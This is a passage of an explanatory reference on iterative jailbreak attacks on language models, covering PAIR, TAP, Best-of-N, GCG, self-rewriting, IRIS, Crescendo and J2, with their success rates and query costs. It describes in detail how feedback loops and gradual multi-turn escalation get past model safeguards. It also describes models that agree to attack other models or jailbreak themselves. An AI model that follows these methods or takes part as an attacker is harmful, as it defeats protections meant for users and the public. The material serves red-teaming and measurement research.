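# Classifying and evaluating iterative attacks on language models

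## What it means to feed outputs back into an attack

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that offer these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks are a single message that somebody wrote once. For others, a person or a program uses the model's latest output to write the next attempt. Researchers use "iterative" for nearly everything of this second kind, including procedures that have little in common.

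In a *prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in material that an application will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of those of its user or developer. The attacker does not need to talk to the model. An outsider is working against the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the weakness to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through one channel. It uses the term more broadly than this report does, calling the planted kind indirect prompt injection and the kind where the attacker is the user direct prompt injection.

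### Who takes part, and what the attacker sees

The *target model* is the model under attack, together with any filters around it. An *attacker model*, if there is one, is a language model that writes or revises the attack prompts. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a little-used language. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge was a program that looked only for stock phrases of refusal, and 2.7% when it was a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answer was. On one of the three targets, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

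Attackers also differ in what they can see. With *white-box* access, they have the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With *black-box* access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only the finished text. This makes a large difference to an attack that feeds outputs back, because a score can show that a failed attempt came close, which a one-line refusal usually cannot.

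A *query budget* is the largest number of calls to the target that an attack may make. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count every response the target generates as one call, even when several arrive in a batch, and count calls to the attacker model separately. The usual measure of success is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an output that the judge accepts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the measure counts requests, not attacks. They re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, and found that the higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the other had drawn a single response.

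### Five questions about a loop

From here on, a *feedback loop* means a procedure in which something produced in one attempt changes the next attempt. The five questions below can be used to describe any such loop. They were written for this reference and don't come from a published taxonomy.

1. *What returns?* It may be the target's text, a score or a gradient. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen for prompt injections, they passed the filter's confidence score back to the attacking program.
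2. *Who reads it?* A person may, or a judge model, or a short program that checks for a phrase. The target itself may read it, if its earlier replies are still in the conversation.
3. *Who chooses the next input?* The reader need not be the chooser. A judge model can grade a reply while a different model, or a random number generator, writes the next prompt.
4. *Where does the loop run?* It may run outside the target, with every call opening a fresh conversation. It may run inside one conversation, or between applications, when one system's output becomes another's input.
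5. *What stops it?* The usual answers are a first success, an exhausted budget or a person who gives up.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a single-turn attack as one that succeeds in a single query, without using conversation history. A prompt that fits this definition can still be the product of a thousand earlier calls, because the definition covers only the conversation in which the prompt works, not the search that produced it.

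The terms *static* and *adaptive* do not correspond to any one of the five questions. A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target, whereas an adaptive attack is adjusted to the target's responses or its known defence. Someone who reads a paper about a filter and then writes one prompt to get round it has therefore made an adaptive attack without using a loop.

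### Repetition, revision by hand and revision by program

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), is the clearest case of repetition without feedback. A program makes small random changes to the surface form of a harmful request and sends it to the target, and a judge model grades the reply. After a failure, the program returns to the original request and draws new random changes. It uses the output only to decide when to stop, not to choose the next changes. Hughes and colleagues tested this on 159 requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 0.6% when each request was sent once, unchanged, 41% with a hundred varied attempts, and 78% with ten thousand.

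Sometimes an attack works without even random changes to the request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a small, old open model, a hundred times each. Every request drew at least one reply without a stock refusal phrase. The model judge counted at least one reply as a success for half of the requests, compared with about 42% in an informal check by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to the same model 50 times, at a setting that makes its replies more random, and measured an ASR of 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two figures come from different judges, so they don't show which approach is stronger, but plain repetition does well enough to be a baseline that more sophisticated attacks should beat. The baseline is weaker on three commercial models, where Hughes and colleagues found that 500 varied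 attempts achieved between 3.5 and 22 times the ASR of 500 identical ones.

A human attacker revises quite differently, by reading a refusal, forming an idea of what triggered it and trying something else. The idea may come from anywhere. Nasr and colleagues collected attacks of this kind through an online competition with more than 500 participants. A program can sometimes take over this manual work. Crescendo, an attack that works through several turns of one conversation, began as a manual technique, and its inventors later had a second model do the writing.

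In automated revision, a program makes the choice that a person would otherwise make. PAIR and TAP use one language model to refine prompts against another. Other programs follow gradients, evolve new prompts from the best earlier ones, or train an attacker model with the judge's verdict as its reward. Nasr and colleagues describe all of these, as well as human attacks, as versions of one four-step loop. That description fits the structure of the attacks but leaves out who does the choosing, and the choosing requires most of the skill and resources.

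### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 1%) and someone runs it 100 times (k = 100), the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 392 attempts, the number in the lopsided comparison above, the probability is 98%.

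The formula applies to one request with a fixed p, and it can give a wrong result if p is an average over a whole benchmark. Take a hundred requests with an average p of 1%. If every request has a p of exactly 1%, a hundred attempts on each will break about 63 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts on each will break only one. Published averages seldom show which case applies. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), a replication of Best-of-N on Llama-3-8B, found 26,946 successes among 795,000 prompts, or 3.4%. If all 159 requests had shared that rate, a hundred attempts on each would have broken about 97% of them, but the pooled count does not show whether they did.

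Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by giving each request its own p, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). They treat attempts as independent only once the request's p is fixed. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. This is far slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula. Using a hundred attempts per request, the model predicted the ASR at a thousand attempts to within about two percentage points on average, compared with twelve for a simpler baseline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that in a finite set of requests the decline eventually becomes exponential, because the single hardest request comes to dominate the average.

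*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analysed the original Best-of-N results as "independent attempts" but corrected that phrase in an appendix. Hughes and colleagues had stopped sampling each request at its first success, so the data contain fewer attempts for easy requests than for hard ones.

All this concerns attacks that ignore their own failures. With feedback, the assumption of independence itself goes, because the prompt in attempt i depends on the replies to the attempts before it. Write p_i for the probability that attempt i succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The probability of at least one success becomes

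1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k)

and nothing keeps the p_i equal. Imagine an attacker who starts at 1% and gains one percentage point from every refusal. Ten attempts then succeed with a probability of about 43%, whereas ten independent attempts at 1% succeed with a probability below 10%. An attacker can also learn the wrong lesson and spend the rest of the budget on variants of a hopeless prompt, in which case the later p_i stay near zero and repetition would have done better.

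Experiments support both possibilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that TAP, which uses feedback, had a higher success rate than Best-of-N, which relies on repetition, at a budget of 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%). At 100 calls, Best-of-N led with 96.0% against 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure. With five separate starting points and up to five revisions each, it reached 64% on Vicuna-7B, another small open model. With one starting point and up to five revisions, it reached 16%. The second setup had both fewer starting points and fewer calls, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. I would not expect the simple formula to predict either number, since a call that continues a failing line of revision is less useful than one that starts a new line.

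### Why the label matters

A defence that holds against one kind of iterative attack may fail against another. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. The original tests had used fixed sets of known attack prompts, or generic search programs with little computing power. Those programs were iterative, but a reader could learn almost nothing from that label about how a defence would fare against someone who studied it. Different iterative attacks also call for different remedies. Capping the number of calls hampers any attack that needs many of them, while hiding a filter's confidence score hampers only attackers who use the score.

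The label also affects how large a budget seems reasonable. He et al. treat calls to the target as scarce, because providers limit the rate of queries and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. Nasr et al. assume ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Both choices suit their purpose, but a 95% ASR from the second kind of study is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could manage in an afternoon. A high ASR alone also doesn't show whether the attacker found a weakness or just kept asking, and those two findings call for different degrees of alarm.

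### Finding a technique and using it

The difficulty of an attack can mean two things. *Discovery effort* is the time, skill, access and money needed to find or obtain a technique. *Deployment effort* is the time and skill needed to use it once it is known. This pair of terms was coined for this reference.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) shows how much more effort it can take to find an attack than to reuse it. GCG is a white-box method that searches for a short string of text to append to a request. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words), for a total of 256,000 queries. The attacker also needs the expertise to set up the search and a model whose parameters they can inspect. Someone who later comes across a working string only has to paste it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some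 of these strings work on many requests and carry over to other models, so many people can use the result of one person's search.

A successful attack prompt is not always easy to reuse. Best-of-N takes little skill to run, and Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a hundred attempts on GPT-4o, enough for an ASR of 50%, at $9. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. At that rate, a user who tries five times has a 67% chance of at least one success and a 0.03% chance of succeeding every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter ASR, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds. This is closer to what someone can expect from a prompt copied from a forum, though the ordinary ASR suits an attacker who needs only one answer.

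The distinction matters most for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation of misuse over time that accounts for how long attempts last and for the release of a universal jailbreak. Before the release, each attacker must find a jailbreak or give up. Afterwards, the only discovery effort for everyone else is looking the technique up, even if its inventor spent months on it. A severity scale that grades jailbreaks by effort therefore has to specify whose effort it measures.

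## PAIR and TAP: one model refining prompts against another

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is the standard example of a feedback loop that runs without a person. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* as a middle ground between handwritten jailbreaks, which take a lot of human labour, and gradient searches such as GCG, which take many queries and produce unreadable text. PAIR needs only black-box access and produces prompts in ordinary language.

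### One cycle of PAIR

A run starts from one harmful request. The attacker model receives instructions describing its task and writes a candidate prompt. The program sends this prompt to the target in a fresh conversation, gets a reply, and passes both to the judge, which returns 1 (jailbroken) or 0. The run stops if the judge returns 1. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new candidate. The assessment is required because language models tend to do better when they write out their reasoning first.

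The attacker's input includes the whole history, while the target's includes only the latest prompt. Nothing in the target's input shows that it has already refused two other versions of the same request. A provider could detect this by comparing a customer's conversations.

The judge sees one exchange at a time. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%), but it also accepted 16% of the exchanges that they had rejected. The researchers chose Llama Guard, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It wrongly accepted only 7%, but missed 47% of the jailbreaks that the experts had recognised. Such errors distort the final count, and inside a loop they also disrupt the attack. When the judge wrongly accepts an exchange, the run ends without a jailbreak, and when it misses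 a success, the attacker keeps revising a prompt that already worked.

### How much the revisions contribute

By default, PAIR runs 30 separate streams of at most three prompts each, for a maximum of 90 calls to the target. Chao and colleagues chose these limits because most successes came on the first or second prompt of a stream. When they let streams run past 50 prompts, the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

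The first prompt in a stream cannot depend on feedback, so some of PAIR's success must come from drawing 30 opening attempts from a well-instructed attacker. This makes PAIR more like Best-of-N than its name suggests. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) tested whether longer streams would help. With 15 rounds instead of three against Llama 2 7B, PAIR gained only two more successes, or 11% of its total. A rival method that also used a numerical loss, a measure of how far an attempt is from its goal, made 37% of its successes after the third round. The paper attributes PAIR's small gain to refusals, which give the attacker little useful information and, after several rounds, tend to make it drift away from the original request to avoid them. These results suggest that PAIR is limited by poor feedback, which more rounds do little to offset.

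### What TAP adds

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is an extension of PAIR by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2024), in *Tree of Attacks*. They had noticed that PAIR's parallel streams often opened with nearly identical strategies, since every stream starts from the same instructions, and that most of the attacker's prompts had wandered off the subject. TAP repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variants of each surviving prompt (four in the experiments).
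2. An evaluator model deletes variants that no longer ask for the original information, before the target sees them.
3. The program sends the remaining variants to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the run.
4. If no reply scores 10, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

With one variant per step and no pruning, TAP is the same as PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP against GPT-4 Turbo, then removed the off-topic check and branching one at a time. The full version succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. The off-topic check also keeps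 off-topic prompts out of the history the attacker reads, where they made the next prompt more likely to be off-topic too.

In the best-known result, against GPT-4o (new in May 2024), TAP had an ASR of 94% on 50 requests, with an average of 16.2 queries to the target. PAIR had an ASR of 78% with an average of 40.3. GPT-4 was the judge both during the attack and in the final scoring, so the researchers also labelled the replies by hand without knowing which method had produced them. By those labels, TAP's ASR was 88% and PAIR's was 62%.

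TAP had a higher query limit than PAIR, however. It could make up to 400 queries per request, while PAIR could apparently make only 60, since it averaged exactly 60.0 on Llama 2 7B, where it never succeeded. The difference hardly matters against a weak target, because TAP stops early. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used 116.2 queries on average and PAIR 55.0. TAP's higher limit may explain some of its lead.

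Later comparisons have not reproduced such a clear ranking. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allowed each method up to 50 modifications per question. Across eight models, TAP averaged an ASR of 0.64 and PAIR 0.61, but on GPT-4 PAIR led 0.80 to 0.71. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, PAIR was clearly more effective than TAP on two small open models.

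### What "twenty queries" counts

The twenty queries in the PAIR paper's title are calls to the target, averaged over successful runs only. The count includes all parallel streams, since a single stream makes at most three calls. In the main results, only two targets average below twenty: Vicuna, with 10.0, and an early Claude model, with 13.7, an average based on the 3% of attacks that succeeded. GPT-4 took 23.7 queries and GPT-3.5 took 33.0. The title fits an experiment in the appendix better, where the average was below twenty for five of seven targets.

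An attacker cannot know in advance which requests will succeed, so failed runs are part of the price. If s is the success rate, q the average number of queries in a successful run and B the budget that each failed run exhausts, the number of queries spent per success is

q + B(1 − s)/s

For GPT-4, with s = 0.48, q = 23.7 and B = 90, this comes to about 121. For Llama 2, where PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests with an average of 56 queries, it is 2,216. Mehrotra and colleagues averaged over failures as well as successes, which they give as a reason why PAIR appears to need more queries in their paper than in the original. The two papers' query counts are therefore not directly comparable.

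Neither paper's headline figure includes calls to the attacker or the judge. In PAIR, every target call comes with one call to each, so a failed run with 90 target calls makes 270 model calls. TAP makes an attacker call and an on-topic check for every variant, including those that never reach the target. Its 60% reduction on GPT-4o therefore applies only to target calls, and the reduction in total computation must be smaller. Chu and colleagues counted modifications to the prompt because they considered the methods' own "steps" impossible to compare fairly. In their tests, TAP took 772 minutes to work through 160 questions and PAIR took 701, though they warn that delays at outside services affect these times.

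The published dollar costs are also hard to compare. Chao and colleagues report about $0.03 for a successful attack on Vicuna, while Mehrotra and colleagues report less than $3 per request on commercial models, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. A provider that wants to detect an attack will care mostly about calls to the target, but the attacker also pays for calls to the attacking and evaluating models.

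### Results on newer models

PAIR's success varies widely across recent models. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation platform, scores robustness on a scale where 100 is safest. Under PAIR, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 75, Gemini 3 20 and GPT-4o 5. Gemini 3 scored about 95 or higher on the platform's two tests of direct jailbreaks, so those tests would have revealed little of its weakness to an iterative attack.

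The largest re-measurement that includes both attacks covers three Anthropic models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models labeled it a success. TAP's attack success rate was 8.5% on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. PAIR's was 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, though the Fable 5 run was incomplete.

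The fall from 94% to under 9% can't be attributed to progress in safety training alone, because Franco used different requests and judges and a much smaller version of TAP, with at most 36 target calls per request by the original formula. The smaller budget may have made little difference, since most successes came within one or two refinements. The judge inside the loop is a bigger concern. On Opus 4.8, the five-judge panel confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR successes that the loop had flagged. The attack stopped whenever the loop's judge flagged a success, so many runs ended on a false positive with budget left. With a stricter judge in the loop, the attack might have found more real jailbreaks.

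Franco also tried an attack that persuasively rephrases each request once, with no feedback. It succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5, far below TAP. Against Fable 5.1 it reached 7.6%, within about one percentage point of TAP. The benefit of a loop over a good single attempt thus varies between targets, even among one company's models. The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1.

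In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models made better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target's score on a general knowledge benchmark exceeded the attacker's. The 2024 TAP experiments used the small Vicuna-13B as the attacker. Repeating them with Vicuna-13B today would be weak evidence of how well PAIR or TAP works with a current attacker.

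### Loops guided by gradients and mutations

GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient to estimate which changes to an appended string would make a compliant answer more likely, then tests a batch of candidates and keeps the best. Unlike PAIR, it doesn't use a model to read the target's reply and suggest a better approach. But in PAIR, a refusal doesn't show whether a compliant answer has become more likely.

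AutoDAN and GPTFuzz start from human-written jailbreaks. AutoDAN, which needs white-box access, uses a genetic algorithm to alter and recombine prompts and keep the better-scoring ones. GPTFuzz needs only black-box access. It mutates its starting prompts at random and has a small model judge the replies. In both methods, the score determines which variants are kept but gives no guidance on what to change next.

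| Method | What returns | What produces the next prompt | What people supply beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Reply and verdict | Attacker model | Instructions, examples, judging rules |
| TAP | Reply and score | Attacker model, with an evaluator pruning | Instructions, examples, judging and relevance rules |
| GCG | Gradient and loss | Search program | The kind of answer to aim for |
| AutoDAN | Score from the model's internals | Genetic algorithm | Existing jailbreaks |
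| GPTFuzz | Judge model's verdict | Random mutation and selection | Existing jailbreaks, judging rules |

The type of loop affects the finished prompt in ways that defences can detect. Chao and colleagues tested a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The test was static because it used prompts developed against the undefended model. Chu and colleagues found that even lightweight defences stopped attacks based on human-written seeds, because the resulting prompts followed similar patterns.

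Chao and colleagues' main results and appendix differ on how PAIR compares with GCG, both in success rates and in query counts. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 54% of the requests in the appendix and PAIR on 10%, but in the main results GCG succeeded on 2% and PAIR on 4%. GCG's query count is 5,120 in the appendix and 256,000 in the main results. The paper's claim of a "more than 250-fold improvement" in efficiency matches the lower count, which is 256 times PAIR's 20 queries. The higher count is 12,800 times PAIR's.

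### The human work inside the loop

PAIR runs "without human intervention", as Chao and colleagues describe it, only after people have written the attacker's instructions, chosen strategies for it to try and decided what the judge should accept. PAIR has three sets of instructions, based on logical appeals, appeals to authority and role-play. Each contains examples of adversarial prompts and explains why they might work. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a simpler attack, calls these instructions "highly sophisticated and complex". Chu and colleagues list PAIR and TAP as methods that need no initial jailbreak, unlike AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. This is correct in that the search does not start by modifying an existing jailbreak, but the attacker's instructions already contain human-written examples.

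When Chao and colleagues removed the examples, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less inventive. Removing the written assessment of what to improve lowered the rate to 87%. That six-point drop may be noise, since the same attacker and target scored 88% in the main results. The choice of strategy had a large effect, with the role-play instructions alone producing 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks.

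TAP depended less on the details of its instructions. When Mehrotra and colleagues used a shorter version without the examples or the written assessment, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 84% to 82%, though the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0. Branching and pruning can apparently make up for missing examples. But the shorter instructions still included a general strategy, so this experiment does not show how TAP would do if the attacker had to find its own.

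Changing the evaluator reduced TAP's success rate far more. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of GPT-4, and the same written rules, the rate fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator kept mistaking failures for successes, and the average run ended after 4.4 queries. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of judge inside the loop hardly affected success when they allowed many attempts. They had a separate judge check every output afterwards, so a wrong verdict during the attack could not hide a later success. Together, the two results suggest that the judge matters more for deciding when to stop than for guiding the next revision. Mehrotra and colleagues also tried two evaluators that used neither TAP's written judging rules nor its off-topic check. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 4% of requests with a program that looked for stock refusal phrases, and on 26% with Llama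 Guard. Because these tests replaced the evaluator as well as the rules, they do not show how much the rules contribute.

These attacks also need an attacker model that won't refuse the task. GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacker than the much smaller Vicuna (69% against 78%), which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3.5's safety training. Panfilov and colleagues retrained their attackers to stop them refusing, and Franco used models whose safeguards others had already removed.

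These attacks therefore still need human design, but they remove the need to write each prompt by hand. People do most of the work during discovery, and anyone who obtains the finished program can reuse it. It is less clear how easy the program is to deploy. Mehrotra and colleagues write that automated attacks are open to "anyone without an understanding of LLMs", yet later say that using their own code "requires a degree of technical knowledge". The design work may also continue after the program is released. PAIR performed poorly against Llama 2 and the early Claude models, and Chao and colleagues suggest that such targets may require people to rewrite the attacker's instructions.

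## Self-rewriting and Crescendo: attacks that reuse the target's own words

PAIR uses a separate attacker model to revise prompts. In other attacks, the target does part of this work by rewording the request or by producing harmless text that later messages can build on. These attacks are harder to classify because the target's output becomes part of the next input even when the attacker learns nothing from it. Their inventors also tend to call them simple, which could mean several things.

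### Rewriting by the target

In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), Takemoto starts from the hypothesis that a model able to recognise a forbidden request can also word it in a way that gets past its own safeguards. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 rephrases the original question neutrally, to give the search a fresh starting point.
2. The target rewrites the text in milder language.
3. The program sends the new text to the target in an independent call, as an ordinary question.
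4. A judge model, again GPT-3.5, decides whether the reply answers the question. If it doesn't, the target rewrites its latest version again.

After five rewrites the program returns to the first step, and after five such starts (25 rewrites) it gives up.

As in Best-of-N, the reply to the harmful question only determines whether the program continues, and the program never includes a refusal in the next rewriting call. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so the procedure is still a feedback loop, but it carries no information about why an attempt failed. Repeated softening can change the text's meaning, which may be why Takemoto found that extra starting points raised the success rate more than extra rewrites did.

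The main test used 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The ASR was 81.0% on GPT-3.5, 85.4% on GPT-4 and 83.3% on Gemini Pro. But many of the questions needed no attack. When Takemoto sent each one unchanged 25 times, the three models answered 34.4%, 46.9% and 55.9% of them at least once. The set includes requests for financial advice and help with political lobbying, which the models often answered without an attack. The illegal activity category is more informative because GPT-3.5 never answered those questions unchanged. It answered 60.0% of them after rewriting, compared with 26.7% under PAIR. On a second set of 50 harmful requests, the ASR was 80% on GPT-3.5, 88% on GPT-4 and 72% on Gemini Pro.

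The GPT-4 result may rest on a smaller sample than the others. Every per-category figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 10%, which would be expected with ten questions per category but very unlikely with the thirty in the dataset.

Successful runs on the 390 questions took an average of 3.1 to 4.1 iterations, depending on the target. Failed runs used 25. Each iteration makes two calls to the target, one to rewrite the text and one to answer it. Using the previous section's formula for iterations per success, which includes failed runs, each success against GPT-3.5 took about 10 iterations, or 20 calls to the target and 10 to the judge.

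Takemoto tested whether a model is better at finding wordings that work on itself by having a different model do the rewriting. With Gemini Pro as the rewriter, the ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 81.0% to 65.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, the ASR on Gemini Pro fell from 83.3% to 67.1%. These results seem to support the hypothesis, though another model's wordings still did better than plain repetition.

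### Explaining a refusal

Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, also feed the refusal back. Their method, IRIS, uses one model as both attacker and target. If the model replies to a request in fewer than 20 words, the program treats the reply as a refusal and asks the model to explain why the attempt failed and revise the prompt, for up to four rounds. Once the model gives a longer reply, a final call asks it to rate the reply's harmfulness and produce a more harmful version. A run makes at most 13 calls.

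A human annotator judged IRIS's outputs on 50 requests. IRIS had an ASR of 98% on GPT-4, with an average of 6.7 calls, and 92% on GPT-4 Turbo, with an average of 5.3. These averages include the calls in which the model acts as the attacker. Ramesh and colleagues compare them with published figures for PAIR and TAP that count only calls to the target, so the comparison understates how many calls IRIS saves.

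The loop contributes less to the attack's success than the name (Iterative Refinement Induced Self-Jailbreak) suggests. Without the final call, the ASR was 68% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4 Turbo, even with two tries per request. The researchers also tested the final call without the loop, starting from a harmless answer to the request. GPT-4 Turbo then produced harmful output for 80% of the requests and GPT-4 for 50%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the loop therefore added only 12 percentage points to the success rate of the final call alone.

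IRIS also depends on a target that is capable enough to attack itself. The ASR was 18% on Llama-3-8B but 94% on the larger and newer Llama-3.1-70B. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at following the procedure's instructions. If they are right, the 18% figure is poor evidence that Llama-3-8B has good safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3 models resisted the refinement step, so the researchers used prompts that GPT-4 Turbo had refined against itself, which meant that a second model did the rewriting, as in PAIR. Together with the final call, these prompts succeeded on 80% of requests against Claude 3 Opus.

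### Crescendo, by hand and by program

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack carried out within one conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks in each message for a little more than the last reply gave, often by referring to that reply instead of naming the goal. A chat model receives the conversation so far with every new message, so its own answers become part of the input.

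The researchers measured how much this contributes on Llama 2 70B, using a three-message conversation meant to elicit profanity. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probabilities of two possible opening words. It was 99.9% when the last message referred back to the model's own text and below 1% when the message named the forbidden word. This is a single mild example on an old model, but it is direct evidence that a request can succeed because the target, rather than the attacker, has supplied the crucial words.

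Russinovich and his colleagues first carried out the attack by hand, on ten tasks and seven systems, with at most four attempts per task. They report success in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of these, a filter caught the output, and the researchers confirmed the result on a version without that filter. This report treats filters as part of the target, so it counts 67 successes. The limit of four attempts is also a poor guide to the number of messages, because after a refusal the researchers usually edited the message and sent it again, or started over if the chat service didn't allow editing. They do not report how many messages this took.

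In the automated version, Crescendomation, GPT-4 reads the replies and chooses the next message in place of a person, but the mechanism is the same. GPT-4 receives a description of the technique with examples of successful attacks, the target's latest reply, and a record of earlier questions with summaries of the answers. One judge scores each reply, a second checks the first judge's reasoning, and a third looks for refusals. After a refusal, the program deletes the exchange from the target's conversation but keeps the failed question in the attacker's record. Editing a refused message by hand has the same effect, because the person remembers the refusal but the target's input no longer contains it.

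Russinovich and colleagues ran the program ten times on each of 50 requests, with up to ten rounds per run. On GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and at least one run succeeded for 98% of requests. The figures for Gemini Pro were 82.6% and 100%. The researchers don't report the average number of calls, but ten runs of ten rounds can take a hundred or more calls to the target per request, not counting calls to the attacker and the judges.

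The figure of fewer than five turns for most tasks comes from a separate set of 15 tasks on five models. It is based on the shortest successful run out of ten, so a typical run may be longer. For 13 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the shortest run was a single turn. A single-turn run has no earlier reply to build on, so these successes don't depend on gradual escalation.

In another experiment, the researchers took the questions from successful conversations with one model and put them unchanged to another. This makes the attack static, because no one uses the new target's replies to choose the next question, but those replies still accumulate in the conversation. Most tasks still succeeded some of the time, though usually less often than with questions written for that target, and the success rate for a few fell to almost zero. Some of Crescendo's success thus comes from the accumulated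 text and some from adapting the questions to the target's replies.

Automated runs against GPT-4 succeeded 63.2% of the time on 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. All ten runs failed on nine of the requests, which suggests that a few requests were much harder than the rest. The researchers then succeeded on all nine by hand. They don't report how many attempts they needed, so their success may have come from skill or just from trying more times.

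When the attack is automated, its results also need to be checked. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used an automated Crescendo against a model that its developers had retrained to interrupt harmful output. The scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful. But the scorers did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so the team repeated five attacks by hand to verify them.

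### J2: a person starts and a model continues

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a person and a model differently. In one conversation, an experienced red teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help attack other models. The researchers then placed this conversation, unedited, at the start of the input to other models. Most of these models also agreed to help, and the researchers call the resulting attackers J2.

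The model then plans an attack, talks to the target over several turns and reviews the failure using a judge's verdict. Its failed conversations stay in its input for the next cycle. The researchers contributed eight strategies for use when the model's ideas failed. They also guided the reviews by hand before writing fixed instructions for them. In the headline result, a J2 attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ASR of 97.5% against GPT-4o on 200 HarmBench requests.

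Scale AI, the company behind the study, keeps the opening conversation private, so anyone else must first find an equivalent.

The five questions from the opening section have these answers for the attacks described so far:

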